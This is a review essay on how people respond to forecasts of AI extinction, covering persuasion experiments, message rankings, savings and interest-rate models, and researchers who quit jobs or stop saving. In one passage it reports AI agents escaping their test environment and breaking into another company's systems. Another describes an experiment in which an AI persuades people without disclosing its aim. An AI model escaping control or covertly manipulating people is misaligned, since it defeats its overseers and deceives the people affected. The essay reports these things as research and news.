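People can live through losing a job, find another one or get help from the state, so they may respond quite differently to the same year in a forecast of extinction. A near date might frighten them far more. But if Witte's model is right, many people who are frightened and see no effective remedy would dismiss the date rather than act on it. We can't infer either reaction from how people respond to forecasts about work.

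Public opinion has also moved since Menon and Zhang collected their data. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In May 2026, most told CBS News (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs. A date like 2030 may seem more credible to Americans now than it did in March 2024. But people who are already worried have less room to become more worried.

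Menon and Zhang surveyed each person only once and recorded what people said, not what they did, so they couldn't observe whether anyone looked for training a month later or whether the extra concern lasted. Bottan and Preuss (2026) designed a newer experiment that goes further in measuring behaviour. Their registered plan, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, is to show 1,500 people one of three videos and then record whether they opt in to improving their skills. One video explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated economics topic. The experiment varies what people are told about technology's effect on jobs, not when that effect will arrive, and it does not concern extinction. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented in April 2026, also studies jobs. It gives people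 information about the risk to their own job and asks about their anxiety and policy preferences.

An experiment closer to the two friends' situation would tell everyone that the chance of extinction is 5%, but tell some people that the danger falls around 2030 and others that it falls around 2060. Researchers could offer everyone a real choice between a modest payment now and a larger one in ten years. People who believed the earlier date and applied it to their own lives should be somewhat more willing to take the money now. If they said they were worried but chose the same payments as everyone else, having no way to act would be an unlikely explanation.

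## What warnings of extinction change in belief and in action

Reading that AI would take people's jobs made Americans a little more worried but didn't change which policies they wanted. Researchers have also tested warnings that AI could kill everyone on the public, a lecture audience and AI experts, mostly to see whether the warnings change beliefs. The evidence about what people do afterwards comes mainly from experiments on other causes.

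### Five headlines about catastrophe

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

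Participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. The catastrophe headlines raised the ratings for catastrophic harms by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was only 0.31. That increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, 69 across the three experiments.

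The evidence on distraction is mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that just missed significance after the same correction. The third, larger experiment found no drop. In the first, the catastrophe headlines even made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, but they make a stronger claim in their article's title.

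Hoes and Gilardi's question about what AI might "cause or be capable of causing" also mixes two beliefs, since someone can think AI is capable of killing everyone and still think it very unlikely to do so. They noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third experiment, people thought present harms were much more likely than catastrophic ones but rated their impact about the same.

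Taken literally, these ratings mean that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than misinformation or lost jobs. The scale may partly explain this, because it stops at 10, so someone who gives misinformation an 8 can give extinction only two points more. But the ratings also look like the answers of the shoppers who offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article focuses on beliefs and does not report the petition results. A change in belief of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, measured right after reading, is not enough to predict those results.

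### An evening at Harvard

Headlines contain almost none of the argument that AI threatens human extinction, so they are a weak test of whether it can persuade people. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

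Soares and Kestin describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody seriously restrains the companies building it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
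|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if people were weighing the arguments, because an argument should change someone's mind most the first time they hear it. But people reported their earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would produce the same pattern in the table.

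The study also had no control group. Some people may have given a higher answer the second time because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who clearly hoped they would, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people, nearly a third of those who began, answered only the first survey, and people who were unimpressed may have been less willing to fill in the second. Soares and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems. They were also studying the effect of their own event.

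Before the talk, the audience already thought extinction or disempowerment about as likely as not, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so they don't represent the public. But their estimate was ten times that of the two friends, and about half of them had ordinary jobs outside universities. The survey didn't ask whether they had changed jobs, given money or stopped saving. If most had not, raising their estimate of the risk from 50% to 57% probably wouldn't lead them to do so.

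### Experts who had heard it before

The ten self-described experts at Harvard are too few to show that experts resist such arguments. Field (2025) surveyed a larger group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Each respondent rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", then read a short text and rated the statements again.

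Field assigned four texts to the experts at random. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, described the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Another was Bill Joy's well-known warning about dangerous technologies, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. After reading, the experts seemed slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects.

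Field thinks experts have settled on seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and that reading a few pages will not change their view. His experiment was too small to establish this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, almost three times the average effect of a fear appeal.

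He also found that 63% of the experts had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Experts who knew less about such ideas were less worried, and Field suggests that ignorance of the arguments explains some of the scepticism. It may, but the correlation was weak (−0.23 for the statement that the risks are overstated), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. If ignorance were the main cause, the experts who knew least should have changed their minds most after reading Russell, as the newcomers did at Harvard. Field could hardly have tested that with so few people per text.

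### Ranking the warnings

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The survey, run in October 2025, showed 1,063 Americans four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times.

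Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that warnings of extinction do not mobilize the public.

The survey can't show whether any of the messages works, because it forced people to choose between them and so measured only how they compare with each other. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 10%. The ranking could be the same if the figures were 40% and 1%. The survey also had no control group, and nobody had the chance to sign anything.

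Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better too.

All four authors work for organizations that try to influence public debate or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to find that it doesn't move people much. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from its own polling that summer, and the new results supported a strategy it was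 already recommending.

They explain the low ranking partly by terror management theory and partly by people having nothing in their own lives to compare with extinction, but they admit that no experiment has tested either explanation for AI. A simpler explanation is that people are more moved by dangers they think are likely. That would fit Hoes and Gilardi's results, in which people rated present harms as much more likely than catastrophe.

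Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to political action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain, so a message about jobs might lead people to take classes rather than write to Congress.

A better test would randomly assign people to different warnings and count who acts. Social Change Lab, a British research group, proposed one on the funding site Manifund. It would measure whether people sign a petition or join a campaign after reading warnings about job losses, surveillance, AI warfare or existential risk. The proposal calls for about 1,600 participants across eight conditions, which allows at most 200 people per condition. If a fifth of people would sign without a warning, a comparison between groups of 200 could reliably detect only increases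 of about 12 percentage points or more, which would be a large effect for a short written warning.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

An increase of that size is possible when people have a conversation instead of reading a message. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid 14,779 British adults to chat with an AI system for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the AI tried to persuade the person to support a particular cause without revealing this aim. In the rest, it discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

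The petitions were real and covered subjects including nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. One opposed facial recognition, but none was about extinction from AI. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second.

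The persuasive conversations had less effect on acts that required more money or effort. In the first experiment, people could give part of their bonus to the organization behind the petition, and the conversations raised the average donation by 8 pence. People could also raise money for the organization by clicking a button up to 100 times. Those who had the persuasive conversation clicked an average of 2.3 more times than the others, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out the petition on child poverty.

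The conversations also made people's opinions of the petitions more favourable, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second.

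The correlations compare types of conversation, not individual people, so they don't show whether a person who came to like a petition was more likely to sign it. They are also imprecise, because with only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.55. The eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, from 16 to 24 points, which left little variation for opinions to predict.

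Two other results are better evidence that persuading people differs from getting them to act. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the AI's best strategies for changing opinions but its worst for getting signatures. Facts raised signing by 16 points, while helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21. Letting the AI combine all the strategies freely raised it the most, by almost 24 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who had.

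The friend who is keeping the pension is in the second group, since both friends already accept the 5%. Someone like that might respond little to more evidence about the danger, and much more to a specific request with a plan for carrying it out. But signing a petition takes a minute, while leaving a career in marketing can cost years of income. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results may not extend to acts with higher stakes, and that it may be hard to get people to talk to the AI at all outside a paid survey.

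### Moved but not giving

If facts are not enough, stronger feelings might lead people to act. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for climate change in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They recruited American parents of children aged 15 or under and had an AI write some of them letters from the year 2050. One group received letters written as if by their own child, using the child's name, age and home, and another received letters written as if by a stranger. Both groups read about a future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. A control group read the same two forecasts as a factual report.

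Parents who read the letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050 but were no more supportive of climate policies than those who read the report. Everyone received a 50-cent bonus, which they could give to a tree-planting charity. The share who gave it was 3 or 4 percentage points higher among those who read a letter, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A letter from one's own child did no better than a letter from a stranger.

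The experiment is less conclusive than its size suggests. An increase in giving of as much as 9 or 10 points is within the margins of error. Powdthavee and colleagues had also decided in advance to analyse only parents who opened both futures, which left 1,654 of 2,422. If they assigned the 2,422 evenly across the groups, about 82% of the control group remained but only about 62% of the parents who were supposed to read letters. The parents who stayed to read the letters may have cared more about the future to begin with. That could explain some of the extra empathy, and it would make the lack of extra donations more surprising.

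This may be partly because the letters made the good future seem less likely than the factual report did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Powdthavee and colleagues found this in an analysis they had not planned, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a vivid account of disaster can make people care more about avoiding the disaster but also doubt that anyone will avoid it.

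Voelkel found a similar gap when testing ten well-known climate messages. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. However, the most successful message that Goldwert and colleagues tested did increase climate advocacy.

People give up an email address more readily than money, which explains some of these differences. The content of the messages may also explain some. Goldwert and colleagues' best message was about taking part in campaigns, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the AI asked for a particular signature. The letters from 2050 described what was at stake but left parents to work out what to do. Warnings of extinction by AI usually do the same. Soares's audience heard an hour of discussion about whether AI would kill them, but the survey afterwards measured only their beliefs.

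### Do events move people more than warnings?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, publicized worldwide, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout this period. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In the polls they cite, the share of people worried about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%.

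One death seems to have drawn more people to the subject of regulation than years of expert warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search data are a rough guide, because searches jump with the news and are weak evidence of lasting concern. The death also involved a danger different from extinction, and parents can want to protect their children from chatbots without believing that AI could kill everyone.

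A better example for extinction would be an AI system escaping its operators' control. That happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The American research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. Its focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions while listening to a script.

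In late July, participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer sounded like scaremongering.

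This is weak evidence because Engagious gives no number of participants and no scores, and it did not assign people at random to the two scripts. It also made other changes between the rounds. In the August script, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could the choice of messengers, since a conservative who distrusts technology executives might have found almost any substitute more convincing.

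Most of the participants had never heard of the incident before the researchers described it, so it reached them as a new and better argument in a message rather than as an event that had changed the public mood. Their responses therefore add to the earlier studies by suggesting that people may find a warning more believable when it includes something that has already happened. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear war. They argue that the 1983 television film *The Day After* influenced opinion because its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

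Engagious also found that people in the July groups supported its six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that is typical, campaigners could win support for such rules without persuading anyone that extinction is likely, and support for regulation would be a poor measure of whether the incident made people more afraid.

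The same problem affects comparisons of polls from before and after the summer. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely American voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. More than eight in ten favoured human oversight and wanted companies held responsible for harm. The institute campaigns for such measures, and paired statements can make the alternative look unattractive. Even if the figure is accurate, support has little room to rise, whereas concern that AI might end the human race could rise much further, since it stood at about four in ten in the 2025 YouGov polls.

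Comparing two polls could show the incidents' effect on opinion only if both asked similar samples the same question. Even then, a higher figure in the autumn could be a response to Coxon, who resigned and gave his warning in September. Comparing people who had heard of the Hugging Face incident with people who had not would also be inconclusive, because people who worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it. Pollsters would learn more by asking people they had interviewed before July the same questions again, and whether they had since written to a politician, given money or changed any plans.

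## How expecting a catastrophe changes saving, work and family plans

Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, is not saving for retirement. He told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he has a retirement account from his time at Google but has not paid into it for about a decade. Centrum.cz's *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod* dates the interview to 21 October 2026. Soares puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 50%. By a simple calculation economists use, someone with that belief should still save something.

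### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Suppose a person earns money in the first half of adult life and lives on savings in the second. They reach the second half with probability *S*, and if they don't, the savings are no use to them. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Suppose also that the person cares about later life as much as about today, apart from the risk of not reaching it. If they save a fraction *s* of their income, their expected wellbeing is

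ln(1 − *s*) + *S* ln(*s*)

plus a constant that depends on the interest rate and doesn't affect the choice. Saving a little more costs them 1/(1 − *s*) in wellbeing now and gains them *S*/*s* in expectation later. The best choice is where the two are equal, which gives

*s* = *S*/(1 + *S*).

| Chance of reaching later life | Share of income saved |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 85% | 46% |
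| 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

Hardly anyone saves half their income, since real people have state pensions and spend more years working than retired. In the table, the share saved changes little until survival becomes quite unlikely. For the two friends, a 5% risk lowers it from 50% to 49%. If the yearly risk stayed the same until they were 67, they would have an 87% chance of escaping an AI catastrophe and would save 47%. In recent US life tables, about 15% of 40-year-olds die before 67 anyway, and few people treat that as a reason to have no pension. So on this model, the friend who stopped paying into a pension has cut back far more than a 5% risk of death can justify.

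The results change much more if AI affects what survivors earn. Call current earnings 100 and later earnings *y*. The best amount to save becomes (100*S* − *y*)/(1 + *S*). A worker who is certain to survive and expects to earn 50 later would save 25 and spend 75 in each half of life. If the worker then learns of a 15% chance that AI kills everyone, and expects it to take their later job if it doesn't, they should save 46, because losing the wages raises saving far more than the risk of death lowers it. They would have to put the chance of extinction above two-thirds before they saved less than the original 25.

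If AI instead made every survivor rich, with a later income of 300, the same worker would want to save nothing and borrow more than they currently earn. Elon Musk takes this view of pensions. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he argued in January 2026 that AI, robotics and cheap energy would make conventional retirement saving unnecessary. But if the worker thought wealth and the loss of all wages were equally likely for survivors, they would still save about 32. The bad outcome largely determines the choice, because savings are worth much more to someone with no other income. Unless someone thinks extinction is very likely, how much they save for retirement should depend more on what they expect survivors to live on than on their p(doom).

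### Six researchers and their pensions

Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers how likely they thought a catastrophe was and whether it had changed their finances. Mint and the Greek newspaper Ημέρα, in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), describe the researchers' answers. The third column below applies the simplest version of the model, in which survivors have no later income.

| Researcher | Stated chance of catastrophe | Share to save on the model | What they do |
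|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas Kirsch | No overall figure | – | Has changed nothing |
| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | 46% | Saves more |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Under 33% | Saves nothing for retirement |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, possibly within five years | Under 33% | Spends no time on retirement planning |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | 23% | Plans much as he otherwise would |
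| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a century | 0.1% | Pays in the maximum |

Yampolskiy, who is the most certain of extinction, pays in as much as he can. He explains that his estimate leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if he survives. That is a reason to save, but under the model it justifies saving only a thousandth of his income. His saving is easier to defend because his forecast covers a century. If the yearly risk were constant, a 99.9% risk over that period would leave him about a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years, and he should save about 20% of his income. According to Ημέρα, he also avoids luxuries, so he may have little else he wants to spend the money on.

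Other forecasts are harder to reconcile with saving the full amount for retirement. The psychologist Paul Bloom, quoted in *you can't really bet on doom*, describes meeting a computer science professor who gave humanity a 99% chance of extinction in about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor dodged the questions, and Bloom suspected that the professor could see where they were leading. Under the model, anyone who retires after those ten years should save about 1% of the usual amount. If the professor was saving more, that would suggest that he was exaggerating, that he had never applied the forecast to his own life, or that he saved out of habit.

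Like the worker who expects to lose later wages, Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, saves more because he thinks AI could eliminate many jobs. About half his portfolio is in global index funds. Much of the rest is in companies that would profit from an AI boom, including the computing firms CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix. If the boom doesn't come, he expects to lose money on these companies but to have many years of wages to make up for it. The investments therefore pay best in the future where his job is least secure. Yampolskiy, by contrast, will not invest directly in laboratories that build advanced AI.

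Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and founded a policy non-profit, saves partly to give himself and his family security and peace of mind. A model in which money matters only when someone spends it leaves out that benefit, so it understates the value of having savings.

Soares has gone further than the model recommends, since even a 50% chance of survival would justify saving a third. But it is unclear how much his belief changed his behaviour. His contributions stopped when he left Google, and American workers can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. Mint's *I don't save for retirement now* says he questioned whether he would live long enough to need the money, which could explain why he never started another plan, though moving to a non-profit can also leave a person with less to save.

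Kirsch, who used to work at Google DeepMind, understands why some colleagues have given up saving but would not recommend it, because the future is uncertain and people can still influence it. Seven personal finance and AI experts consulted by Business Insider in January also advised people to keep saving.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Six people are too few to show how savers in general respond to a threat of extinction. The closest evidence comes from the Cold War. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had saved less when nuclear war seemed more likely. He measured the threat by the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster.

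The Bulletin had moved the clock's hands only about a dozen times by then, so Slemrod had few changes to learn from. Inflation, taxes and pension rules, which all affect saving, also changed over the same decades. The clock reflects experts' opinions, which ordinary savers may not have shared or even known.

In 1990 Slemrod compared wealthy countries, using surveys that asked people whether they expected a world war. Where the share expecting one was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about four points lower. This difference seems far too large to be caused by fear alone. Suppose each additional person who expected war thought it 50% likely and, as in the model, cut their saving by a third. National saving would then fall by about 3%, say from 10% of income to 9.7%, whereas Slemrod's estimate implies a fall to 6%. Countries whose citizens feared war probably differed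 in other ways that affected saving, such as how generous their state pensions were.

A later study with the political scientist Bruce Russett used answers from individual Americans, so differences between countries could not explain its results. People who thought nuclear war less likely tended to save more. But a gloomy person might both expect war and see little point in saving, and someone short of money might be gloomier about everything.

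Research on ordinary mortality gives the basic idea more support. In *YOLO: Mortality Beliefs and Household Finance Puzzles* (2019), Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle surveyed people about their chances of living to various ages. The young were too pessimistic and the old too optimistic. In a standard model of lifetime saving, these beliefs made the young save 26% less, and retired people spend their savings 27% more slowly, than they would have with accurate beliefs. People's actual saving also correlated with their beliefs about survival, after the researchers controlled for income, education and attitudes to risk.

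Heimer and colleagues traced part of the error to overweighting rare causes of death. If young people also overweight extinction by AI, warnings about it could lower their saving by more than the 5% would justify. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Workers who fear for their jobs

Under the model, workers who fear losing their jobs to AI should save more, but American workers with that fear expect to save less. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) studies the employed members of a Federal Reserve survey panel of about 1,300 household heads. In December 2025, about 10% of respondents feared losing their own job to AI, and 60% expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry.

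Among the workers surveyed, the proportion who expected to save a lower share of their earnings the following year rose from 11% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. Across both years, those who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than other workers who were similar in many ways, including whether they had already been saving less.

One explanation is that these workers had no money to spare. In 2025, 35% of those who could no longer afford what they had bought a year earlier expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who still could. The two worries also seemed to reinforce each other, as workers who could afford less were especially likely to expect to save less if they also feared for their jobs.

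Timing could matter too. The worker in the model saves before losing the later wages. Someone who expects to be laid off next spring might save more until then, but next year they will have less income and will need to use their savings. A fall in saving that year would therefore be consistent with the model.

The survey's wording may also have affected the result. Chapleau and colleagues defined saving as the share of income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who responded to AI by moving money into shares, as Gleave did, could truthfully say they would save less. The survey recorded only expectations, and some workers who said they would save less may have saved as much as before.

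### What interest rates might reveal

If enough people expected AI to kill them or make them rich, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates can therefore help to show when investors expect advanced AI. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

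*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here *g* is the growth rate of people's spending, σ measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another, and ρ measures how much less they care about next year than this year. People who expect rapid growth want to borrow against their future wealth, so a higher *g* raises the interest rate. A yearly risk of extinction raises ρ by about the same amount as the risk, because people care less about a year they may not live to see.

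With logarithmic utility, σ is 1. If ρ is 1% and spending grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the level Chow and colleagues use to define a successful transformative AI, would raise the rate to 31%. With growth still at 1%, a 50% chance of extinction over ten years would add almost 7 points, bringing the rate to about 9%. The friends' 5% would add only half a point.

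In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2%. This suggests that the people who hold most of the world's money do not share Soares's forecast. But half a point is too small to distinguish from everything else that moves interest rates, so bond prices can't show whether investors agree with the friends. Investors may also be wrong if they think extinction is unlikely.

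Chow and colleagues checked the part of their argument about growth using inflation-protected bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher real interest rates, and in four countries with long records, higher rates tended to come before faster growth. This evidence doesn't show what happens when investors fear extinction, because investors have never clearly expected it.

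They also accept several exceptions. Expecting growth might not make people want to borrow if AI brought new goods that kept extra money just as valuable, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. Uncertainty about growth can lower interest rates, because people save in case they are among the losers. The risk of extinction should still raise rates in the first two cases. It would not if everyone ignored it, but far-sighted investors could move the market even if ordinary households ignored the risk.

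Investors who expect a catastrophe may not find it worthwhile to trade on that belief. Someone who expects everyone to die can bet against long-term bonds, but profits only if other investors become frightened before the catastrophe. They could instead borrow heavily and spend the money, but banks limit how much most people can borrow, and they would have to repay the loan if they turned out to be wrong.

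*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a reason to save more. In his model, AI replaces all human workers, and the income from their jobs goes to whoever controls the AI. In the main version, each household's share of the AI labour is proportional to the capital it owns when that happens, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more. Households therefore save to get richer than one another before then. Since they all do it, none gains on the others, and all of them spend less in the meantime.

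In Maresca's model, interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition, even though so much saving might be expected to push them down. Households want to own capital because it will bring them a share of the AI labour, while lending money brings them none. Lenders therefore demand a high interest rate to make up for the lost share, even as the return on capital itself falls.

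His numbers depend on the assumptions that wealth at one moment permanently decides who controls AI and that all households share the forecasts of people who follow AI closely. He admits the second is unlikely. His model also leaves out extinction. But if he is right about the motive, interest rates could jump because people expect to die, to become rich, or to compete for what AI produces, and the jump alone would not be enough to tell which.

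### Leaving a job or a degree

Leaving a job or a university changes a person's daily life more than altering a pension contribution does. Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 24 million views within days. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, says that Coxon also gave up stock options in a company rumoured to be about to go public.

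The next day, Paul Christiano, who had a similar fear, made the opposite choice. Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, joined the company's board and its safety committee. According to Axios, he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better safeguards, in which case "most people could die". He and Coxon disagreed less about the danger than about where they could help reduce it. Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda, who have stayed at their companies, made the same judgement as Christiano.

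Other employees have kept their jobs and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from staff of the leading AI companies. Signing can annoy an employer, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly someone believes a warning. Krueger has given up more for his beliefs. He says he has devoted his life to reducing the risk and turned down enormous financial incentives to work in the technology industry.

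Some people can change course without starting again. In Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, the campaigners Brendan and Randan Steinhauser discuss their work against AI catastrophe. Brendan had helped to build the Tea Party movement and run a Senate campaign, and Randan had worked on political campaigns in more than 30 states. They now use the same skills and contacts to try to win over Republicans, parents and religious leaders, which makes the move easier than it would be for a marketing manager who retrained as a machine-learning researcher.

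Some students have left university. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Alice Blair had taken permanent leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people. Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate, gave Forbes a different reason to leave. He argued that if AI is going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes a year from an already short career.

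Jurković's argument works even if nobody dies, and a student could accept both it and Blair's. Blair and Kaufman also had jobs to go to in the field they cared about. Many students leave university for a promising job, so before attributing Blair's and Kaufman's choices to fear, a reporter would have to know whether they would have turned down the same jobs if they had been less afraid.

Research on Huntington's disease provides better evidence about education. In another study published in 2013, Emily Oster and her colleagues compared people who had started with the same risk of inheriting the disease. Those who learned they had the mutation completed less education and job training than those who learned they did not. The researchers estimated that a 10% shorter working life would reduce college completion by about 4%. A 20-year-old who applied the friends' estimate at a constant yearly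 rate would lose about 11% of their expected working life, so the effect on their education should be similarly small. The illness itself may have interrupted some people's education, in which case the effect of expecting a shorter life was smaller than estimated.

### Children, shelters and protest

Krueger has chosen not to have children. He thinks a child born now might well die before the age of five, but the friends think their children have a 95% chance of getting through the next ten years without an AI catastrophe. In England and Wales in 1900, about 15% of babies died before their first birthday. Parents then had less choice about having children, but many who could have avoided it did not see those odds as a reason not to have any.

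No survey seems to have measured how many people are avoiding parenthood because of AI. In Caroline Hickman and colleagues' 2021 study of climate anxiety, about 39% of young people said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Being hesitant is very different from deciding not to have children, particularly at 16, and people already unsure about parenthood may find climate change an easier reason to give than money or the lack of a partner.

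In 2016 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a piece of land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The disasters he mentioned included an attack by AI, a synthetic virus and nuclear war. When asked about his preparations in 2023, he said that none of them would help if AGI went wrong. The supplies could still be useful in a smaller disaster, so owning them is weak evidence of what he expects from AI.

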